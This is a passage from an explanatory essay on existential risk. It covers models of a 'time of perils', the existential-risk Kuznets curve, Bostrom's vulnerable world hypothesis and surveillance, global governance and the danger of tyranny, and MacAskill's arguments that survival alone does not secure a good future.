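fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is the gain during the perilous period and cannot exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe world, multiplied by that world's value. Thorstad gives the following figures for removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%.

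| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The value of reducing existential risk is therefore very large only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who has the same chance each day this year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first person has strong reason to spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

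The model also shows why Ord needs both of his strands. If the risk is 20% in every century, preserving humanity's potential for one century adds at most v. If this century's risk stays at 20% but some safeguard reduces the risk in every later century to 0.1%, the future's value rises from 4v to 800v. Such a safeguard would easily count as an existential eucatastrophe if it was unlikely to arise otherwise. Thorstad would reply that nobody has shown how an institution founded today could keep working, or keep producing successors, for millions of years.

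Thorstad is equally doubtful that the fall in risk will happen by other means. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, but future technology will be more powerful still, so their own reasoning seems to imply that risk will rise. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but Thorstad finds this hope lacking in detail. He takes greater unity between countries as an example. A country with 5% of the world's people might already care about their safety, so merging it into a united world would multiply the number of people it cares about by at most twenty. That gain is large, but much smaller than the argument requires.

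Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up very little of the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates. An engineered disease could travel between planets along with people, and a hostile superintelligence that controlled Earth would be unlikely to spare a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but humanity will not have them for millennia.

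These objections are to particular arguments and do not show that the risk will stay high. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the time of perils, which some people think is the most likely way for it to end. The stakes can be large even for someone who doubts that the risk will fall. If they give a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table and a 90% chance to no fall at all, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16v to them, compared with 0.1v for someone who is sure that the risk will never fall.

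### Would richer societies buy safety?

Thorstad thinks that one of the best arguments for a time of perils comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first version in 2020, and the economist Philip Trammell joined him for later ones. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at a given moment. If X is the hazard rate added up over all future time, the chance of survival is e^(−X). X is the continuous form of the earlier sum of risks, and survival is possible only if X is finite.

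If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress means that people spend less time at each dangerous level. Suppose a civilisation has to cross a stretch of technology where the hazard is 1% a year. If the crossing takes 50 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the chance of getting through is 61%. If it takes 25 years, the chance is 78%. Stopping along the way would eventually be fatal, because the hazard would stay above zero forever.

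If the risk per century never heads towards zero, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. But in some borderline cases, a permanent acceleration turns certain catastrophe into a good chance of survival. Suppose the risk in century n is 1% divided by the level of technology. If technology grows as n, the risk is 1%/n and humanity eventually fails. If it grows as n², the risk is 1%/n² and humanity has a 98.4% chance of lasting forever.

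None of this gives any reason to expect that more technology will mean less danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and let x be the share of A that it actually consumes. It gives up the rest by banning dangerous processes or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard is then proportional to

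A^α × x^β,

where α is above zero, so that technology always raises the hazard unless policy changes, and β is greater than both α and one, so that restraint is effective.

Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and technology quadruples. If society keeps consuming everything it can, the hazard quadruples too. If it consumes only half of what it could, consumption doubles and the hazard is unchanged. If it consumes a third, consumption still rises by a third and the hazard falls by more than half.

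A planner has more reason to make this choice as society grows richer. Extra consumption does less for people who already have plenty, while their lives, and the future they could lose, become more valuable. At first it is worth accepting dangerous technology for higher living standards. Later it is worth giving up some consumption for safety, so the hazard rises and then falls. Economists call a similar rise and fall in pollution an environmental Kuznets curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call theirs an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth may increase the danger in the short run, but people face fewer dangerous years because they become rich enough to turn to safety sooner, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains in discussing the first version of their work.

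A Kuznets curve can arise at any discount rate, so the planner need not care much about the distant future. But the benefit of extra consumption must shrink fast enough as people get richer. Otherwise the hazard may fall too slowly for X to be finite, as with the 1%/n schedule. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in 2020 that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields sharply diminishing returns.

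Thorstad criticises that first version, in which the danger came from the amount people consume. He objects that engineered diseases and rogue AI come from technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the earth, for example, could also send one towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model escapes his criticism, and it does make the hazard rise directly with technology. But the formula still assumes that enough restraint can bring the hazard as close to zero as the planner likes, no matter how advanced technology becomes, and the asteroid example is a reason to doubt this.

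Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves discuss further limits to the case for faster growth. Without a planner who responds, the case applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up. If dangerous technologies speed up while safety measures improve at their old pace, X can go from finite to infinite. The case is also weaker when the danger comes from the act of inventing something, as it would if each new experiment carried its own chance of catastrophe. Faster progress would then bring the experiments forward without changing their number, and only stopping would avoid them. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Growth beyond that rate would still trade safety for consumption.

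The most doubtful assumption is that a planner decides how much to spend on safety. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, so each country would rather leave the cost to the others, and the future people who stand to gain most cannot vote or pay. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives these as the main reasons markets and governments are likely to spend too little on it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise treats a lack of coordination as something that could prevent the Kuznets curve from appearing.

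A contributor to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, thought that the level of consumption was not the key variable. States may pay for weapons and other dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich their citizens are. If so, growth will make safety more affordable, but the hazard may not fall until states also trust one another to hold back.

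## What could keep risk low, and at what cost to freedom?

If states build dangerous weapons because they fear one another, wealth alone will not make them stop. Individuals pose a similar problem once a handful of people can do as much damage as an army. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that some inventions may be too dangerous for any world that polices its citizens and constrains its states as weakly as ours does.

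### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

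Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. This is partly why only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could persuade his colleagues to keep quiet only by telling them the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, students would wonder why, and some would work it out. No government could remove all the metal and glass from the world. Before long somebody would destroy a city, and others would follow.

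According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, or cooperate with each other when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

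Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is far short of an existential catastrophe. He chose this threshold because he thinks a disaster of that size would be enough to justify drastic prevention. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

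| Type of vulnerability | How it leads to devastation | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy destruction (type 1) | A few malicious people can cause it | Easy nukes | Policing that stops individuals in advance |
| Temptation for the powerful (type 2a) | States gain by using a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
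| Temptation for everyone (type 2b) | Very many people gain from an act that does slight damage | Global warming of 15–20°C | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
| Hidden danger (type 0) | People go ahead because they have underestimated the risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Better risk assessment, which everyone must heed |

Scientists have overlooked hidden dangers before. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, they calculated that the bomb would explode with a force of 6 megatons, and at most 8. It reached 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would contribute nothing. Nine years earlier, other scientists had calculated that the first nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the lithium calculation and not the atmospheric one.

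### Four ways to make a vulnerable world safe

One of the four general responses Bostrom considers is to stop technological development. That would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Another way to keep risk low is to change what people want. But Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from weapons that anyone can use by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next such weapon will be. Killing 15% of humanity would take over a thousand attackers if each could kill a million people, but only one if each could kill billions.

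A simple model could produce figures like his. Suppose the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall within any of six successive factors of ten, and that there are enough potential attackers to cover the whole range. Halving the number of potential attackers removes log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one factor of ten, and therefore 0.3/6 = 5% of the risk. If the range covers only three factors of ten, halving removes 10%.

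Changing motives could do more where only a few states have the dangerous technology. A first strike would be much less tempting if the rival powers felt about each other the way Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom is more pessimistic about cases where everyone is tempted. He suspects that half the world's people would do something slightly harmful to save less than 1% of their income. Even if people became altruistic enough to resist until the saving reached 2%, that would prevent disaster only if the actual saving fell between their old limit and 2%.

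That leaves policing and global governance. To prevent attacks that are easy to carry out, a state would have to notice anyone preparing one and stop them in time. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck, deliberately given the Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones record continuously, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. The officers can question the wearer or send the police.

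Bostrom calculates that such a system could cover everyone on earth for less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. He does not claim that anyone could build it for that now. He adds that it might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

Global governance would deal with dangers that come from states. A world authority could order all countries to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect them as intrusively as necessary. Some dangers would require both global governance and monitoring of citizens. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone. The authority would not need to be a democratic world government to prevent devastation. Bostrom points out that a sufficiently dominant superpower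 could do it, though he recognises that people may have other reasons to object.

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to act if we waited until a black ball came into view. International agreements can take decades, and a blogger could publish instructions for mass destruction at any time. The surveillance system could be built in advance and left mostly switched off, but he admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce this risk, he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information they need. He leaves open how likely this is to work in practice.

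Bostrom says that his hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, and that he has mostly left out the reasons against because they are already well known. He does not conclude that anyone should build a panopticon, though critics often miss this. One reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an online essay that attacks the hypothesis, complains in the comments that the essay treats positions Bostrom merely analyses as ones he advocates.

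### How much government does safety require?

The idea that world government could prevent catastrophe is at least as old as the atomic bomb. According to *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein leaned towards strong central control, and Russell thought world government would be the basis for individual freedom. Yet the Pugwash Conferences, the meetings of scientists that followed Russell and Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war, are decentralised, and national groups came to host almost all of them.

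Ord wants much less central power. In a passage from *The precipice* quoted on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, he warns that running the world as one big country could increase existential risk, either by leading to global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity would be safer with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future.

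How much freedom people would lose depends on the technology. If only large states and a few laboratories can make the worst weapons, the bare minimum may be inspections that most people never notice. But it may include surveillance of every home if anyone can make such weapons in a kitchen. Ord's principle therefore does not rule out Bostrom's panopticon. Bostrom wants powers to prevent acts that nearly everyone condemns and to resolve disputes that could devastate civilisation, and he says that his argument does not support wider powers.

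Ord (2022), in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, a contribution to a United Nations report, describes what such an international body would need. It would have to foresee risks, and he wants it to be at the forefront of forecasting. It would also need the trust of the public and the elites in many countries. To earn that trust, he suggests learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which tries to set out the scientific consensus openly and with contributions from all nations. The body would have to coordinate states that bear unequal burdens, and it would need strong and lasting support because those states would be giving up some of their sovereignty.

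Ord admits that this support does not exist yet, but notes that states created the United Nations after the Second World War and thinks new crises could have a similar effect. He cites national constitutions as evidence that institutions can last, since some have bound people for hundreds of years while allowing later generations to amend them. This is encouraging, but hundreds of years is far short of the thousands of centuries for which he wants humanity to be safe.

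The website that reprinted the piece, as *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, disagrees with him about trust, arguing that it has to grow from communities upwards and that political elites are unlikely to generate the necessary legitimacy. This is a serious difficulty for any institution that might have to order a country to stop a profitable activity before a disaster has proved the order right.

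Ord also has more modest proposals. In *The precipice* he recommends screening all DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens, giving a senior official in each major power responsibility for existential risks foreseeable within 20 years, and exploring whether to make it an international crime to impose a risk of human extinction deliberately or recklessly. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he suggested that seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords could go to representatives of future generations. He also acknowledged that institutions that must never fail might "protectively overreach" and unnoticeably diminish humanity's potential in another way.

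Voters may also reject the sacrifices needed to keep risk low. The philosophers Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would require them to reduce existential risk even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices. They think governments do not need to appeal to the far future, because standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use, implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. If so, governments could make people a good deal safer without new powers or great sacrifices, though this may not be enough for existential security.

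### Can better defences take the place of control?

Some dangers might become manageable if protection improved faster than the means of attack. Bostrom argues that people should therefore slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This can work even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order of invention still affects the risk. Suppose a new weapon carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month until a defence exists. Developing the defence a year earlier would then avoid a risk of about 1.2%.

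Bostrom, for example, would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because it could make bomb material easier to produce and slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for that. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Instead of selling DNA-making machines to anyone, a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order. Such measures restrict some researchers but no one else.

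Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has turned a similar idea into a political programme. He calls it "d/acc", which Haig explains in *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto* is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin wants to accelerate technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. The fields listed in the description of the 2024 *d/acc closing panel* with Buterin, Hanson and Dourado include biodefence, computer security, physical resilience and tools for judging what is true. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, Buterin thinks that defence and decentralisation support each other, because people who can protect themselves are less attractive targets and have less need for a powerful protector.

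Biology is perhaps the best case for this approach, since a vaccine protects people without anyone having to know what their neighbours are doing. One participant in the online discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argued that very good vaccines or protective equipment could make mass surveillance unnecessary, even if an extremely dangerous biological technology appeared.

The approach fails where defence is much harder than attack. Nobody knows how to protect a city from a nuclear explosion inside it, and Bostrom allows that no such protection may be possible. If attack still has the advantage when both sides have the best possible technology, developing defences first only delays the danger. Even Buterin accepts that decentralised defences may not be enough for advanced AI. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) reports that he proposed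 legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and a global "soft pause" built into industrial hardware, which could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. A pause on that scale would need the kind of global coordination that d/acc otherwise tries to avoid.

### Would space settlement or the end of invention make us safe?

Settling other worlds is another way to become safer without a world police force, because a disaster on one world need not reach the rest. Suppose people live on three worlds, and each population has a 1% chance of dying out in a given century from local causes such as an asteroid impact. The chance that all three die out in the same century is one in a million. But if a disaster that reaches every world has a 0.1% chance of happening, the total risk is about one in a thousand, however many more worlds people settle.

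Settling other planets does little to protect against engineered diseases and hostile AI, which could reach those planets too. It might be more useful against tyranny if some settlements stayed independent, since people under a dictatorship would have somewhere to flee.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would probably make humanity less safe. Long-range nuclear missiles travel through space, so in his view space technology has already made nuclear war more dangerous. He also shares Thorstad's worry that someone could misuse a system for deflecting asteroids. Settlements that became independent, and perhaps biologically different, would have reasons to fear one another but no shared government. Deudney would put off colonisation and concentrate on arms control and Earth's problems.

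Supporters can reply that great distances would make attacks difficult, but the early settlements would be within the solar system, where distance is unlikely to help much. Ord told Fitch that humanity might need some kind of constitution to stop its future civilisations from trying to destroy each other. He would leave such questions until humanity has reached existential security, so he cannot rely on distant settlements to achieve it.

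The danger might also end if people discover almost everything there is to discover. Bostrom defines technological maturity as economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. Few new dangerous inventions, which he calls black balls, could then appear. If, for example, ten remained to be made before that point and each had a 2% chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

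People would still have to live with the inventions afterwards. If each of the ten carried a continuing risk of 0.1% per century, the combined risk would be about 1% per century, and humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. A ceiling on technology prevents new dangers, but it makes humanity safe only if people can also control the old ones. It could make some of the old dangers permanent, because nobody could invent a better defence.

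### Could the safeguards make a tyranny permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that some measures to reduce catastrophic risk could be worse than the risks themselves. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's book on global catastrophic risks, Caplan (2008) considers why the totalitarian states of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China were not defeated in war, and Stalin and Mao died in power, but later leaders had less faith in the system and began to dismantle it.

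Caplan therefore regards succession as the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts. In a post on Econlib (2005), he argues that such a regime needs successors who believe in it, but while freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind. What these leaders see abroad undermines their belief, so the regime risks producing a reformer if it exposes them.

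Caplan worries about two kinds of change that could remove this dilemma. The first is technology that solves the problem of succession. If medicine could extend life indefinitely, a dictator would not need a successor, and if brain scans could detect disloyalty, no secret reformer could rise through the ranks. The second is movement towards world government. A totalitarian world state would have no rivals to keep up with and no freer country to make its officials doubt the system.

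The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that ordinary people would also lose the ability to "vote with their feet" against a bad world government, because there would be nowhere else to go. People who leave a badly governed country escape its policies and put some pressure on its rulers. A world government wouldn't face that pressure, even if it began as a democracy.

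Bostrom accepts much of this. He warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He also describes robots that could replace human workers and an AI police force that could suppress any resistance. Rulers would then depend much less on their subjects' cooperation. Past dictators needed soldiers to obey and workers to turn up, which gave their subjects some power over them.

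The measures that would best protect a vulnerable world are thus close to those Caplan fears. In a later Econlib post (2008), he estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this is guesswork. The figure also includes regimes that humanity might eventually outlive, so it is not a direct estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe. But he argues that people who turn to world government to reduce catastrophic risk could easily prepare the way for something worse.

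Assuming extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, global surveillance is worth having if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than it raises the chance of tyranny. Suppose, to use invented figures, that without surveillance there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of tyranny. If surveillance reduces the chance of extinction to 2% but raises the chance of tyranny to 5%, the total risk falls from 11% to 7%. If it has the same effect on extinction but raises the chance of tyranny to 10%, the total rises to 12%. Someone who thinks endless oppression would be worse than extinction would require a larger reduction in extinction risk to accept the same increase in the risk of tyranny.

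Nobody has reliable values for any of these numbers. But even a small chance each century that a tyrant will permanently take over a protective system adds up over time, just as a small risk of extinction does. The safeguards against abuse therefore have to last as long as the safeguards against catastrophe.

Bostrom replies that if states would build mass surveillance in a panic after the first disaster anyway, a careful project begun in calmer times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism. He also thinks that protection against devastation could be worth some extra risk of tyranny. The first argument is reasonable if states are very likely to build such a system after a disaster. Otherwise, the careful project creates a danger that might never have existed, and a later government that wants to abuse the system will already have it.

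Decentralised defences are less open to this objection because they have no central system to capture, but they could also protect dictatorships. Nazi Germany fell because foreign armies were able to invade it. If nobody could successfully attack anyone else, there would be fewer wars, but tyrants would have less to fear from abroad. They would still face Caplan's dilemma as long as some countries remained free.

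### What protection exists today?

The institutions for controlling the worst weapons are too weak for even a modest version of Ord's plan. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Ord had called for its renewal in *The precipice*, and in 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and neither side had carried out on-site inspections since 2020.

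The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no organisation to check that its members comply. Ord put its annual budget at $1.4 million. He proposed raising this to $80 million, in line with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and adding the power to investigate suspected breaches. In 2022 the member states set up a working group to strengthen the convention, but by the end of 2025 they had not agreed on a way to verify compliance.

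Nuclear and biological weapons ought to be relatively easy cases for Ord's bare minimum. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nearly every country has already promised not to make biological ones.

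## Is survival enough for a good future?

A civilisation that kept its worst weapons under control could last for a very long time without using that time well. Bostrom's maxipok rule ("maximise the probability of an OK outcome") does not address this possibility. An OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom described maxipok as a rule of thumb at best, but in an earlier paper he had written that utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four".

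MacAskill and Assadi give an example in *Beyond Existential Risk* of how Maxipok can go wrong. Suppose new bioweapons have created a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If surviving without this government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, while accepting it has an expected value of 95. Following Maxipok would still mean accepting the government, because it removes the risk of extinction.

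To see what the rule leaves out, let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts, and K the value of the future if humanity does avoid it. An action changes these to P′ and K′. The action's total effect on expected value is then

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. The world government's existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a net loss of 4. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the existential impact.

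That would be harmless if the second term were always tiny. It would be if every future were either almost worthless or very good and nobody could create one in between, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Bostrom had suggested something similar, but Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that their version is implausibly strong and that Bostrom probably would not have accepted it. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* adds that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false and should be judged by whether people would do better by following another rule. Both points are fair, but whether another rule would do better depends largely on how much futures without a catastrophe differ from one another.

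### Survival times flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, argues that they differ enormously. He models the expected value of the future as

S × F,

where S is the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century. F, or flourishing, is the expected value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is roughly what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes. MacAskill illustrates the model with a survival chance of 80% and flourishing of 10%, which he says is close to his own view.

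| Situation | Survival | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| No risk of failing to survive | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Slightly better futures | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Best feasible future whenever humanity survives | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Suppose the chance of survival (S) is 80%, flourishing (F) is 10% of its maximum, and the expected value of the future is the product of the two. Guaranteeing survival would add 2 percentage points of value, the same as raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5%. Perfect flourishing would add 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general, the ratio between the gains from perfect flourishing and perfect survival is S(1 − F)/[F(1 − S)], which is above one whenever F is lower than S. The ratio rises to 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%, and to 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%.

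Nobody can solve either problem completely, so the ratio measures the room for improvement, not how much anyone can achieve. The model multiplies survival by flourishing, so increasing either by a tenth of its present level has the same effect. But survival can rise by at most a quarter, from 80% to 100%, while flourishing could rise tenfold.

*The Basic Case for Better Futures*, the supplement to the series, develops two further reasons MacAskill gives for favouring flourishing. The first, from Trammell, is that a world that would have died out without someone's help is probably badly coordinated or vulnerable, so the future gained by saving it is likely to be worse than average. The second is that flourishing is more neglected. Almost everyone has selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe that might kill them, but few people have any reason to care whether the distant future achieves 10%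 or 50% of what it could.

The ratio also depends on where one draws the line between survival and flourishing. Flourishing of 10% could mean that every future is a tenth as good as the best one, or that one in ten is the best and the rest are worth almost nothing. MacAskill defines an existential catastrophe as a near-total loss of value, so if humanity became locked into one of those nearly worthless futures this century, that would count as a failure to survive. The chance of survival would then be 8% and flourishing 100%, making survival the larger problem even though the expected value would still be 8%.

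His argument therefore depends on there being many futures of middling value. MacAskill and Assadi expect such futures because different groups may divide up the resources of space. If the groups that use their resources in the best way control 30% of the total and the others produce little of value, the future is about 30% as good as it could be, and a small change in that share changes the future's value only slightly. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if space were divided among vast numbers of groups, their differences would average out, every such future would be about equally good, and preventing extinction before the division would again matter most. The disagreement is partly about how many groups there would be, which nobody knows.

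### How a wonderful future could fall short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of futures come close to the best. They define a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. They admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious on this definition, since it implies that a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction would be better than many futures that seem wonderful. They do not say that anyone should take such a gamble.

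Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, which often seemed normal at the time, even to the victims. MacAskill and Moorhouse think factory farming may be a similar wrong today. Tens of billions of animals a year live in misery on factory farms, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Opponents of abortion would point instead to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care equally about all nations would point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. These judgements conflict, but on nearly every moral view the world has some enormous flaw that most people tolerate.

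Wealth and technology might remove such flaws. To test this, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives on a restored earth or beyond it, and animals suffer very little. Even this society could make serious mistakes, and avoiding one mistake may mean making the opposite one.

| Question | One possible mistake | The opposite mistake |
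|---|---|---|
| How many people should there be? | A small, very happy population, if the total amount of wellbeing is what counts | A vast population with modest lives, if a life adds value only above some higher level of wellbeing |
| What rights should digital minds have? | Owners treat them like any other software | They receive the vote, soon outnumber humans, and human values disappear |
| What makes a life go well? | Beings live in constant bliss without knowledge, friendship or freedom | People live rich and varied lives, although only pleasure matters |
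| Who should have the rest of space? | Whoever arrives first takes it and wastes it | People leave it empty, although they could have filled it with good lives |

A society could survive and still be a bad one without anyone in it feeling that something is wrong. People who never exist cannot object, and engineers could design digital minds that enjoy their servitude.

A single mistake matters much more if the value of the future is the product of several factors rather than their sum. If society achieves 50% of what is possible on each of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, the average score is 50%, but the product is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) points out that even scores of 90% on ten factors give a product of only 35%.

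In MacAskill and Moorhouse's version, each of the five factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The expected value is again about 3%. The best future in a thousand scores 0.48, so an average future achieves about 6.5% of that. Only about 1.5% of futures achieve at least half of 0.48.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be good at deciding how to use space. If all five factors always took the same value, the expected product would be 1/6, or about 17%, roughly five times the figure for independent factors. The number of factors is also a guess, and the model cannot represent futures worse than extinction. It helps explain how a future could be good in most respects and still lose most of its value, but it doesn't justify any particular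 figure for flourishing.

### Which moral views make a near-best future hard to reach?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "fussy" if few likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. They ask whether any plausible view is easygoing. The answer depends largely on whether value is bounded, meaning that no future, however large, could exceed a certain value.

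Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, has no such ceiling. If twice the resources can support twice the wellbeing, a near-best future has to use almost everything within reach. That includes about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A near-best future would also have to use its resources well, because some uses of matter and energy may produce far more wellbeing than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

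Other evidence points the other way. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi note that sensations such as brightness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus. In their straw polls, most people would refuse to risk an even chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They remain agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the likely ones. Total utilitarians can be fussy on a much weaker claim, since a future falls below half of the best if its resources are, on average, used less than half as well. MacAskill and Assadi also point out that almost all possible uses of matter are worthless, but this does not show that almost all likely uses are. Almost no arrangements of matter are working cars, for example, yet General Motors reliably makes them. This point counts against *No Easy Eutopia* too.

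A view that puts a ceiling on value is not always easygoing. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any distant aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the value curve is almost a straight line, so in practice the view is as fussy as total utilitarianism.

The remaining option is to put an upper limit on the value of the difference that humanity makes. Suppose that x units of good things have a value of x/(1 + x), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If one common-sense utopia around one star is one unit, it is worth 0.5. A civilisation that filled all 10²² stars within reach with equally good lives would be worth almost exactly 1. Now suppose that life around one of those stars is as bad as life around each of the others is good. If the view counts good and bad things separately, the bad star subtracts 0.5, and the future falls just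 below half of its possible value even though only one star in 10²² is bad.

If the view instead subtracts the bad things from the good ones before applying the formula, one bad star among 10²² makes no noticeable difference, so this version is easygoing. But it implies that a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness would cancel out and be worth nothing, while adding one utopia around one more star would raise the value to 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this hard to believe, and conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

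### Would people aim at the good anyway?

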